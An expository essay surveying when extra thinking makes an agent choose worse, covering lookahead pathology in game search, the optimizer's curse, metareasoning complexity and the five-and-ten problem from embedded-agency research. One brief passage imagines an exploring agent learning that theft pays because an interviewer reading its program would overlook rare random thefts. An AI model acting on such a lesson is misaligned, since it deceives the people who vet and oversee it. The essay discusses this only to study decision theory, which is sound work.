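The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that some delays have a physical cause. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical problem that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport assumes that the donkey's position after any given time depends continuously on where it started, so a tiny change in the start makes only a small change in the result. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. For any time limit,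 some starting position between the bales must therefore leave the donkey at neither one when the time is up, because otherwise a tiny change in the start would move its final position from one bale to the other.

No physical device can be guaranteed to make an either-or choice within a fixed time if the choice depends on a quantity that varies continuously. Lamport applies this to a driver who must decide whether to cross a railway before a train comes. The common suggestion that the driver stop whenever he is undecided doesn't solve the problem, because he then has to decide whether he is undecided, and the same argument applies to that choice. Random disturbances don't solve it either, since they are as likely to push a driver into indecision as out of it.

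The argument concerns whether the agent can choose at all, so it applies even when both options are equally good. How much it matters in practice depends on how likely indecision is. Engineers encountered the problem in circuits that must register whether a signal arrived before or after a certain moment. A circuit that fails to decide may output an intermediate voltage, which some parts of the computer treat as 0 and others as 1. Lamport explains that the chance of indecision falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short extra wait makes it negligible. He doesn't know how often indecision kills drivers at level crossings, and notes that investigators are unlikely to look for it.

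A digital program avoids most of this trouble because it normally works on stored values that are clearly 0 or 1. The delivery robot can be programmed to act after one run, and almost always will. Lamport's argument rules out a perfect guarantee against paralysis, but it gives no reason to expect paralysis to be common.

### Choosing how to choose

An agent that wants to spend the right amount of time thinking must work out what that amount is, which also takes time. It could first decide how long to spend working that out, but then it would have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Savage may have had this regress in mind when he suspected that including the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

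Economists face a version of this problem when they explain mistakes. They may suppose that finding the best action takes too much thought, so people use the best procedure they can manage instead. But finding that procedure may be no easier than finding the best action.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between $100 and an option that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person has all the information needed to choose correctly but doesn't know what follows from it. They could guess, or try to test the number on a calculator. They may not know whether the calculator is powerful enough, so they could also buy a book of methods, but they may not know which book to buy.

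Lipman adds these possibilities to the model one level at a time. He starts with a set of actions, *A*. The person is uncertain about them, so he adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty and gets a larger set, *D*(*A*). The person is uncertain about the procedures too, so he applies *D* again. Lipman proves that there is a set *O* for which *O* = *D*(*O*), which means it already contains every way the person could improve their view of the options in it. Reaching this set may take a series of steps longer than the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. Once the model is complete, the person picks the option that looks best to them.

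In Lipman's account, the economist goes through the endless series while building the model, and the person being modelled never has to. This answers the charge that optimal thinking with limited powers is a contradiction, but it is less helpful to someone designing an agent. Lipman allows the person's view of the options to be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". A person who always does what looks best could therefore deliberate for far too long because they overestimate how useful deliberation will be.

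### How hard it is to think for the right length of time

The regress can matter because deciding how long to think can be very hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) showed that this is true even in simple settings. In the paper's example, a newspaper company has from midnight to 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. Its computer can improve the routes for each city, and the company knows exactly how much money each hour spent on each city will save.

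With five hours, the company does best by spending three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. The third city's problem yields its large saving only after long work, so one extra hour changes the whole plan. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general version of this problem is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast on every case. Their proof uses the resemblance between the company's choice and packing a bag of limited size with items of different sizes and values.

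They also consider an agent that has to choose one of several actions and has limited time to evaluate them. This problem is at least as hard, even when each action takes only one step to evaluate and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. Choosing which tests or computations to use to find out the state of the world can be harder still.

These results concern the worst cases. If every extra hour on a problem brought a smaller gain than the last, a computer could divide the time efficiently. Conitzer and Sandholm accept that gains tend to shrink, but note that many programs yield nothing while setting up and may improve again after they switch methods. Some single decisions are also manageable. Hay and colleagues study a choice between an option with a known chance of success and another whose chance could be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation subtracts 1% of the value of a success, the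 best plan never needs more than 22 simulations, and a computer can find that plan quickly.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), by Lin and three co-authors, considers agents whose surroundings change while they plan, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the rover can follow its current plan or wait and improve it. The paper proves that finding the best mixture of planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original work.

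The method in the proof runs the planning program until it finishes, records every stage, and then works out when the rover should have stopped. By that time the rover has a finished plan and no longer needs the advice. To decide when to stop without running the program first, the rover would have to know in advance how its planning would develop. Lin and his co-authors also say that metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem, so the rover would have to decide how to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress again. They conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical and turn to approximations that look one step ahead.

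*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) cites this work as proof that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it gives only an upper limit on the difficulty. It is still plausible, as Sezener concludes, that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none and that a little may do better than either. The delivery robot can gain at most 0.4 by choosing the right number of runs instead of taking A immediately. If working out that number loses it more than 0.4 on each trip, it should just take A.

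### Settling the question in advance

Agents can avoid the regress if they don't have to decide each time how long to think. Russell and Subramanian judge whole programs instead, by a standard they call bounded optimality. Suppose a machine *M* can run any program in a set *L*, and let V(l, M, E) be its average performance in environment *E* when it runs program *l*. Program *l* is bounded-optimal if no other program in *L* gives a higher V. V already includes the effect of the time each program takes, because a slow program acts late and does worse.

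The best of the four plans in the robot's table is to run the computation once and act on the result. The robot doesn't have to work out whether a second run would be worthwhile, because its designer already has. Over 1,000 trips, this plan gains 400 compared with always taking A, so even a demanding calculation by the designer could be worth doing. An agent facing a single unfamiliar decision can't spread the calculation over many decisions in this way.

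Human methods can be good programs even when they lead to longer solutions. Griffiths points out that every scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but finding such a solution depends on a gigantic stored table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. They would probably finish before someone who insisted on finding the shortest solution.

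Bounded optimality moves the regress from the agent to its designer, who is also bounded. Russell and Subramanian construct optimal programs for a simple class of machines, with automated mail sorting as their example. For most machines, nobody knows the best program. A program may also stop being the best when its surroundings change. If the bridge were open on only 10% of trips, a robot that always made one run and took B after "open" would average a net 3.9, whereas taking A without thinking would still give it 5.

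Simon's satisficing also ends the regress, because an agent with a fixed standard only has to check whether it has found something good enough. The result depends heavily on the standard. Suppose the robot keeps computing until some route has an expected value of at least 6. If the bridge is open, it will eventually become confident enough to take B. If the bridge is closed, the results will usually make B look worse and worse, while A stays at 5. The robot would never stop computing on three-quarters of its closed-bridge trips, or 45% of all its trips. With a standard of 5, it would take A immediately and gain nothing from its computer.

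A robot that lowered its standard as it went on, as Simon's agents do, would eventually take A, but someone must choose how quickly the standard falls. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers can calculate the best standard for certain problems, but object that this leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed. Satisficing therefore lets an agent decide when to stop with little computation, but how well it works depends on prior knowledge of what the agent is likely to find.

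An agent can also learn, from experience, when further thought is likely to help. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people do this, and use chess to illustrate how much computation selective thinking can save. In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by only 3.5 games to 2.5, although it evaluated 200 million positions per second and he, by the figures they cite, evaluated about three.

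Callaway and colleagues tested a learned rule on a simple task in which a program predicted one of two outcomes. The program gained 1 for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it could first buy up to 29 pieces of evidence. The rule estimated the value of buying another piece from the benefit of that piece alone, the benefit of knowing everything, and the cost. The program learned how to weight these through practice. The task was small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible policy, so they could measure how far the learned rule fell short of it.

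At every cost tested, the learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the best policy. Where the best policy used more than one piece of evidence, the rule scored between 6.78% and 35.8% above a program that looked only one step ahead. This is good evidence that an agent can avoid most of the loss without solving the full metareasoning problem each time. But the rule took 1.25 million practice predictions to learn (500 rounds of 2,500), on a task whose probabilities the program already knew. The evidence was also never systematically misleading, so looking longer could cost more than it gained but could not be expected to make the program's prediction worse.

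## The view that even free thought can worsen a choice

So far the delivery robot has known how reliable its computation is, but suppose it is mistaken. It believes the computation is right 80% of the time, but the program reads the wrong column of the timetable and returns "open" on 44% of trips, whether the bridge is open or closed. On those trips the robot takes route B, which yields 4 on average, and on the other 56% it takes route A, which yields 5. Its average is 0.44 × 4 + 0.56 × 5 = 4.56, compared with 5 if it had not done the computation. The computation was free, so this is a worsened choice and not a net loss.

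The robot expects to average 6. It can't tell from the results that the computation is less reliable than it believes, because a computation that really was 80% reliable would also return "open" on 44% of trips. The robot can still benefit from such a computation, as long as it is right more than 60% of the time.

Thinking for longer can do more damage. Suppose there is also a route C over the same bridge, worth 12 if the bridge is open and −10 if it is closed. After one result of "open", the robot puts the chance that the bridge is open at 73% and prefers B. If it runs the computation again, it reads the same wrong column, gets the same result and treats it as independent confirmation. It becomes 91% confident that the bridge is open and takes C, which is really worth −1.2. The robot averages 4.56 if it always runs the computation once, but about 2.3 if it always runs it twice.

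The harm comes from errors that the robot doesn't allow for when it acts. Researchers have found the same fault in much better reasoners, starting with programs that play board games.

### Searching deeper and playing worse

A game-playing program can rarely follow every line of play to the end. Instead, it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is, using a rough formula called an evaluation function. It then works backwards to estimate the value of each move it could make now, assuming that each player will choose the continuation that looks best for that player. This method is called minimax. In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl showed that in some games looking further ahead produces worse moves, although programmers had assumed it would produce better ones. This effect is known as lookahead pathology.

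Errors can grow in a single backward step. Suppose each evaluation is independently wrong 10% of the time, and a player has two continuations that both lose. The program evaluates both correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it mistakes either for a win, it counts the whole position as a win, so it is wrong about the position 19% of the time. Choosing the continuation that looks best favors those the program has overrated.

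Errors are less likely in other positions. If both continuations win, the program misses the win only when it misreads both, which happens 1% of the time. If one wins and one loses, it misses the win 9% of the time. Whether errors grow overall depends on the mix of positions. Suppose wins and losses are distributed at random, in the proportion that keeps the balance between the players the same at every level. The error rate then rises from 10% to 11.7% after one backward step, 14.1% after two and 16.0% after three. Luštrek (2008) explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* that the evaluation function in Beal's model was equally likely to mistake a win for a loss at any depth. A deeper search therefore added backward steps without starting from better estimates.

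Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in a game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or a 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts the remaining half horizontally and again discards one part. They take turns until one square is left, and the player who moved last wins if it contains a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s in a position, which is a sensible guide and becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

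Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly between two moves when one won and the other lost, so that guessing would be right half the time. With 14 moves left, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 60% of the time. A program that looked 12 moves ahead was right 50.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Looking 13 moves ahead revealed the outcome, so the program was always right. In games of seven moves or fewer, deeper search tended to help.

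### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess programs became stronger by searching deeper, and Nau suggested that this was because the strength of a chess position changes gradually. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, whereas the two halves of a board in Pearl's game are unrelated. To test this, he changed how the board in Pearl's game was filled so that closely related positions had similar strengths, and kept the same moves and evaluation function. With 14 moves left, looking one move ahead now gave the right choice 88% of the time, and looking 12 moves ahead gave it 98% of the time. Since nothing else in the game had changed, this is strong evidence that similarity between related positions can remove the pathology.

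Luštrek found that similarity isn't always necessary. He gave each position a numerical value, rather than just a win or a loss as Beal had, and added a random error to it. Positions near the start of a balanced game are close to even, so a small error can make a win look like a loss. Later in the game, many positions are so clearly won or lost that the same error makes no difference. A deeper search therefore starts from more reliable judgments about who is winning, and this outweighs the growth of errors as values are passed back to the current position.

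Pearl's own explanation was that real games contain traps, his term for positions where the game ends early, such as a checkmate. A program that finds one can assign it an exact value. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this idea on the board-cutting game by adding a check for certain forced wins, such as a full row of 1s, to the evaluation function. He played 100 random games for each depth of search. The modified program showed no pathology on the boards where deeper search had made the original program worse.

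In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these explanations together. They concluded that pathology is most likely when players have many moves to choose from, when nearby positions differ greatly in value, and when the evaluation function can return only a few distinct values. Chess has many moves, but its nearby positions tend to have similar values and its evaluation functions can return many distinct values. These two properties help protect it from pathology, and deeper search can improve play overall. Even so, Nau and colleagues found that looking further ahead was sometimes harmful in two chess endgames, as well as in a modified version of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles into order.

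### A newer search method, and perfect evaluations

Monte Carlo tree search, an alternative to minimax that became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, builds its tree of possible moves gradually, examines promising moves more often, and scores each move by the average of the results found below it. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that the most widely used version of this method can also get worse with more search.

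They invented a family of games in which a player with a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move loses the win with a fixed probability, which they called the critical rate. They ran the program on 500 games for each setting and let it examine between 10 and 100,000 positions per game. When the critical rate was 1, so that every other move lost the win, more search eventually made the program's choices worse under every setting they tried. At 0.9, the effect appeared mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the program spread its search widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

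Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that this can happen when the program evaluates every position perfectly. In the harshest version of the game, with two moves in each position, a program that makes the right first move is still winning after every possible reply. If it makes the wrong one, it is winning after half of the replies. After one more move by each side, it is winning in 75% of the positions that follow from the right move and in 62.5% of those that follow from the wrong one. After another pair of moves, the figures are 69% and 66%. If the program averages over everything it has examined, the difference between its two moves shrinks as its tree grows.

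The mistake comes from averaging over all continuations, which is a poor guide to what will happen if both sides play well. The proof assumes that the program searches its options almost evenly, but the experiments produced the effect even when the search was much more uneven. A result from 2006 shows that this method always settles on the best move given enough time, so more search can make the program worse for a long while, but not forever.

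Nguyen and Ramanujan found that real games contain a feature that can make the method fail, though they did not show that it does fail in a real game. In 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning, according to a strong chess engine.

Luštrek and Bulitko (2006), in *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding*, describe the effect as a practical problem for programs that plan routes. Luštrek later found it common but mild on maps from commercial computer games. The program searched once every *d* steps, where *d* was how far it looked ahead, so it searched more often when it looked less far ahead. Some of the advantage of looking less far ahead therefore came from thinking more frequently, which is not an argument for thinking less.

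### Planning far ahead with a poor model

A chess program can compute the exact result of each move from the rules, but most planners rely on a model of the world that is partly wrong, and their forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. If each step of a forecast has a 90% chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, a ten-step forecast will be entirely right about 35% of the time.

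Sarantinos (2022), in *Teamwork Under Extreme Uncertainty*, makes this argument about Pokémon battles. For every extra turn it looks ahead, a program must guess the opponent's move, the hidden properties of the opponent's team and the game's random numbers, so its later assumptions depend on its earlier ones. His program began by looking only two turns ahead and reached 33rd place in the world in one popular format. He did not report how it would have done with a longer search, so its success doesn't show that a short one was best.

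An inaccurate forecast isn't necessarily worse than no forecast. Suppose the robot is choosing between two routes, each with two legs. It knows how much better one route is on the first leg but has to forecast the difference on the second. Across many such choices, the true difference on each leg is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 1. The robot's forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 2.

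| How the robot uses its forecast | How often it picks the better route |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and compares first legs only | 75% |
| Adds it in as if it were exact | 70% |
| Gives it one-fifth of full weight | 78% |

A robot that plans the whole journey and believes its forecast therefore does worse than one that plans only half. The last row shows that the forecast still contains useful information, but the robot has to discount it heavily to benefit.

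Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem in 2015, for agents that learn a model from limited experience and then plan with it. An agent that plans further ahead can choose among more plans, so it is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the model. They argued that such an agent can do better by planning as if it cared less about the distant future than it does. As the agent gains experience and its model improves, the best planning distance grows.

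### When a simple rule beats a fuller analysis

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a similar argument about human judgment. One of his examples is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person first considers the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, they choose it and ignore everything else they know. If both or neither have one, they go on to the next clue. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that rules like this sometimes predict new cases better than standard statistical methods that weigh every clue. When the clues are already in memory, using fewer of them means deliberating less.

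Gigerenzer's explanation is a trade-off between two kinds of error. Bias is the error a method makes consistently because it leaves something out. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the accidents of a particular sample, so that a different sample would have led to a different answer. Apart from noise that nobody could predict, a method's average squared error is

bias² + variance.

The two-leg journey shows both sources of error. A robot that ignores the second leg has an average squared error of 1, all from that omission. A robot that adds the forecast at full weight leaves nothing out, but its forecasting errors give it an average squared error of 4. If the robot gives the forecast one-fifth weight, its average squared error is 0.8, of which 0.64 comes from leaving out most of the second leg and 0.16 from forecasting errors.

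Simple rules should win when the reasoner has few examples to learn from and the clues the rules ignore would add little. With enough examples, a method that weighs every clue can estimate the weights accurately, so its variance falls and the simple rule's advantage shrinks. Gigerenzer's case against full analysis therefore applies only in certain environments, and it doesn't make a simple rule the better choice for someone with plenty of reliable data.

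### The optimizer's curse

An agent can also deliberate by considering more options. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that an agent that estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if its estimates are right on average. This is because the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normal, with the same standard deviation. With 10 options, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and with 100 options by about 2.5. In a 2007 correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

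An agent can be disappointed by an option and still have been right to choose it. If the agent had no reason to prefer any option before it made its estimates, and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, the option with the highest estimate still has the highest expected value. For example, suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 options will seem to be worth 2.2 more than the average option and will really be worth 1.1 more. The best-looking of 100 will seem to be worth 3.5 more and will really be worth 1.8 more. Considering 100 options instead of 10 therefore leads to more disappointment but a better choice, on average.

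Thinking longer can worsen the choice itself when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the robot knows that route A is worth 5, and thinks up other routes that are each really worth 4. Its estimates for these have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If it considers one such route, the estimate will exceed 5 about 16% of the time, and the robot will average 4.84. If it considers ten, at least one will look better than A about 82% of the time, and its average falls to 4.18.

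Occasional huge errors can do the same damage even when every estimate is equally prone to them. Suppose the options' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the agent reads each one exactly, except that one time in a hundred it misreads the value as 50. With 10 options, the chance of at least one misreading is about 10%, and the agent's pick is worth 8.7 on average. With 100 options, that chance rises to about 63% and the average falls to 6.8, because the agent picks a misread option whenever there is one, and misread options are on average no better than the others.

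Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy called "disciplined skepticism". The agent moves each estimate towards the value it would have expected before the analysis, and moves the unreliable estimates furthest. If the robot knows that routes of the second kind are usually worth about 4, it should treat an estimate of 5.5 for one of them mostly as an error and take A. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also made this kind of correction, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. With this method, an analyst can use the whole set of estimates to judge how much the options really differ, and so how far to move each estimate.

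### Can an agent discount its own reasoning?

Defenders of more thought can reply that, in all of these cases, reasoning would not harm an agent that gave it the right weight. Such an agent would treat the result of a computation as one more piece of evidence, so Good's theorem would apply. A robot that knew its computation was uninformative would ignore the result and get 5. A robot that gave its forecast one-fifth weight would do better than one that didn't forecast.

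Work on games supports the reply. Minimax treats a position as won if any continuation looks won, and doesn't record how sure it is. Suppose a promising continuation has a 90% chance of really being a win and an unpromising one has a 10% chance. If their prospects are independent, a position with two promising continuations has a 99% chance of being a win, and a position with one of each has a 91% chance. Minimax rates these positions as equal, whereas a program that passes the probabilities back would rank the first higher. Abramson reports that such programs had eliminated every pathology observed up to then. The harm came from how the programs combined their estimates, so looking ahead was not harmful in itself.

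The agent still has to find the right weight. The 99% figure is correct only if the evaluation function's errors on the two continuations are independent. In chess, the function can misjudge similar positions in the same way. If one promising continuation is actually lost, the other probably is too, so the true chance of a win is below 99%. To correct for this, the program would need to estimate how the errors are correlated, and 1,000 positions form 499,500 pairs. As with perfect metareasoning, this could take more computation than the original problem.

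Experience can supply some of the answer. Whenever the misled robot's computation returns "open" and it takes route B, it sees the bridge. It expects the bridge to be open on 73% of these trips, but finds it open on 40%. After about 13 such trips, its record will typically favour the 40% figure by 20 to 1. By then it will have lost about 13 compared with always taking A, which is a small loss for a machine that makes thousands of deliveries. But if the computation had wrongly favoured A, the robot would have stayed away from the river and might never have discovered the error.

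A rough discount is often enough. In the two-leg example, any weight between zero and one-half beats ignoring the forecast, so the robot needs to know only that its forecasts are poor, not that one-fifth is the best weight. A bounded agent can learn this for decisions it makes often and whose results it sees, so in those cases the reply is largely right.

This argument is much weaker for an unfamiliar decision that the agent will make only once. The agent has no record of how well it reasons about such things, and if it judges its own reliability by thinking further, the same faults may affect that judgment. Stopping early or following a simple rule is a crude way to discount its reasoning without any calculation. But the agent chooses worse this way if its reasoning is better than it fears. If the robot's forecasting errors had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, it would choose the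 better route 80% of the time by taking the forecast at face value, but still only 75% of the time by ignoring it.

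## The view that reasoning about oneself or one's rivals can backfire

On the fourth view, an agent can choose worse by thinking about its own choice or a rival's, even when every step of its reasoning is valid. An agent's choice depends on its reasoning, and so may the choice of a rival who can anticipate that reasoning. The bridge on the delivery robot's route, by contrast, opens and closes regardless of what the robot thinks. Unlike the robot that read the wrong column of its timetable, some of the agents below have no false beliefs.

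### Taking five dollars over ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent knows its own program and how its surroundings work, and it chooses by proving things about both.

The agent spends a fixed time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Since the agent gets the amount it takes, we would expect it to find no such proof and end up with $10.

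Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it, and will take the 5 because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In standard logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true too.
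4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own program.
5. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

An agent with time for only a short search would have taken the $10. The longer search makes its choice $5 worse, even if thinking uses no resources. Demski and Garrabrant add that further thought doesn't correct the error, because the agent keeps P true by taking the $5.

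*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2012) gives a concrete case in which such reasoning backfires. UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends the act that an agent would have committed itself to before learning its situation. In Slepnev's example, a second program gives the agent a proof, and the agent acts on it if it is valid. Slepnev used Löb's theorem to show that the second program can supply a valid proof that leads the agent to take 5 when it could have had 10, so checking the logic doesn't protect an agent from this kind of bad advice.

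The agent errs by assuming that a true if–then statement about an act describes what the act would cause. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" and "If the agent takes the 10, it gets a million dollars" are both true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. To choose well, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the 10, even if it can prove that it won't. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of such "would" statements don't cover suppositions that are logically impossible.

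Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the 10 gives that act a probability of zero. To calculate what it would get given that it takes the 10, it would have to divide zero by zero.

### Attempts at repair

Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do does not necessarily solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that would leave its usual path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the delivery robot's bridge is now always open, so route B is worth 10. The robot is nearly certain it will take route A. It believes it would take B only if its circuits failed, and that it would then probably drive into the river, so it expects B to be worth only 1. It therefore takes A, which is worth 5, and never learns that B is worth 10 to a working robot.

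*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same fault in logical inductors, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have not yet proved. A logical inductor sets its probabilities through a simulated market, where a trader can make an act look bad by betting against it. An agent using these probabilities then avoids the act, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

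Another repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each act at random with some small probability, at times it can't predict. If the robot took B at random on one trip in 100, it would soon learn that B is worth 10. The counterpart for agents that rely on proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an act immediately takes it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove that taking the 10 yields 10. If it also proved P, it would have proved that taking the 10 yields 0. Because these results contradict each other, it would have proved that it won't take the 10, and the rule would then make it take the 10.

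An agent that explores at random can still learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random act, so the agent might learn from exploring that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would see this and reject the agent.

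The agent could also look for short proofs first. In the simple version of the problem it would then take the 10, because the honest proof is very short. But Slepnev points out that the honest proof gets longer if the surroundings are harder to predict, while the misleading proof stays about the same length because it doesn't have to cover the complicated part. Benson-Tilsen (2014) gives a formal account of how proof-searching agents behave when they have "too much self-knowledge".

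Simon's satisficing avoids the error in this case. Suppose the agent takes the first act that it can prove will yield at least $10. It can prove this of taking the $10 note. If its proof system is sound, it can't prove this of taking the $5 note, because if it did, it would take that note and get only $5. The proof it acts on is always about the act it takes, so the proof never relies on a statement that is true only because the agent does something else. As before, the agent must have the right standard, since with a standard of $5 it might take either note.

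The five-and-ten problem is a proof about one way of building an agent, and people have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory theory of what people do when they consider an act they won't perform. They say their concern isn't that intelligent machines will make this particular mistake.

### Can an agent trust its later reasoning?

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust conclusions it hasn't yet reached. Suppose the delivery robot will search for proofs tonight, and will cross the bridge tomorrow only if it has proved that the bridge is safe. It wants to prove today that this plan is safe. It can show that if it crosses, it will have proved that the bridge is safe. But to conclude that the bridge will be safe, it also needs to know that whatever it proves is true.

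By Löb's theorem, if the robot could prove the statement "if I prove that the bridge is safe, then it is safe", it could prove today that the bridge is safe, without tonight's search. If it could prove the same thing about every statement, it could prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. A consistent reasoner therefore can't prove that all of its own proofs are reliable.

The robot may be able to prove that a weaker set of rules is reliable, and plan to use those rules tomorrow. But tomorrow's robot would have the same trouble trusting its successor, so the rules would have to get weaker each time. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as an obstacle to trusting any reasoner more powerful than oneself, including an improved version of oneself.

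The theorem removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that later reasoning is likely to be wrong. A robot that insisted on a proof of its own reliability might never cross the bridge. People usually trust their arithmetic because it has worked before, and machines can use the same kind of evidence. Garrabrant and four co-authors proved in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later probabilities, although it can't prove that they will be right.

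### Probabilities for one's own acts

The five-and-ten agent goes wrong by drawing conclusions from what it is going to do. Some philosophers hold that an agent can't have probabilities for the acts it is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should not include such probabilities, and Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

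One of Spohn and Levi's arguments concerns betting. The price a person would pay for a bet on an event often shows how likely they think it is. Suppose a woman can take either the $5 note or the $10 note, and someone offers her a $1 ticket that pays $20 if she takes the $5. She will buy the ticket, take the $5, and end up with $24. This doesn't show that she thought she was likely to take the $5, because the ticket gave her a reason to take it. Spohn and Levi tie probabilities to betting, so they conclude that she has no probability for her own act.

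They also argue that such a probability would be useless. Taking the $10 note gets her $10 whether she had a 1% or a 99% chance of taking it. Levi adds that an act she is certain she won't perform isn't an option for her. By that standard, the five-and-ten agent has only one option once it proves that it will take the 5.

Włodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that these arguments don't rule out predicting one's own choice. A bet may be a bad way to measure a belief if it affects the choice the belief is about, but the person can still have the belief. James Joyce argued the same year that people deliberating can form beliefs about their acts without waiting for evidence, because their decision will make those beliefs true. Alan Hájek rejected the main arguments for Levi's view one by one in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

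The replies make a persuasive case that an agent can predict its own choice. Someone still deciding whether to go to a party can think they will probably go. But Spohn and Levi are right that this probability shouldn't affect how good the party seems. The robot that wrongly valued B at 1 broke this rule, because it judged the route by what its own unlikely choice would reveal about its circuits.

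Planning how long to think requires another kind of self-prediction, because the value of a computation depends on what the agent will do after each possible result. Before computing, the robot expects to take route B on 44% of trips. Levi's argument doesn't rule out this probability, because the robot will choose a route later and is now deciding only whether to compute.

### When a rival knows what you know

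Good's theorem doesn't cover games in which an opponent responds to what a player knows. Demski and Garrabrant describe such a game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she can show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*<sup>2</sup> dollars. Bob does best by stating the probability he believes.

If Alice can't look at her card, she should keep it hidden. Bob will say 50%, and she will lose 25 cents. If she can look, she will want to show a Low card, because she then loses nothing. Bob knows this, so he will assume a hidden card is High, and Alice will lose $1 whenever her card is High.

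| What Alice does | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the card hidden without looking | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Looks, and Bob knows it | 0¢ | 100¢ | 50¢ |
| Looks, and Bob wrongly thinks she can't | 0¢ | 25¢ | 12.5¢ |

The last row shows that the information is useful to Alice in itself. It hurts her only because Bob knows she has it. She would do better if she could commit to silence before looking, as updateless decision theory recommends.

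Deliberation can have the same effect. Suppose the game is about a remote digit of π, and Alice loses more the more confident Bob is that the digit is odd. If Bob knows that she has had time to compute it, he will infer from her silence that the digit is odd. Unless she can commit to staying silent, she should be willing to pay up to 25 cents to let Bob see that she has no computer.

### Commitment races

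A player can also lose by working out what an opponent will do. Suppose two robots from rival firms share a charger that holds 8 units of charge. Each can insist on 6 units or accept whatever the other leaves. If both accept, they get 4 each. If only one insists, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they jam the charger and get nothing.

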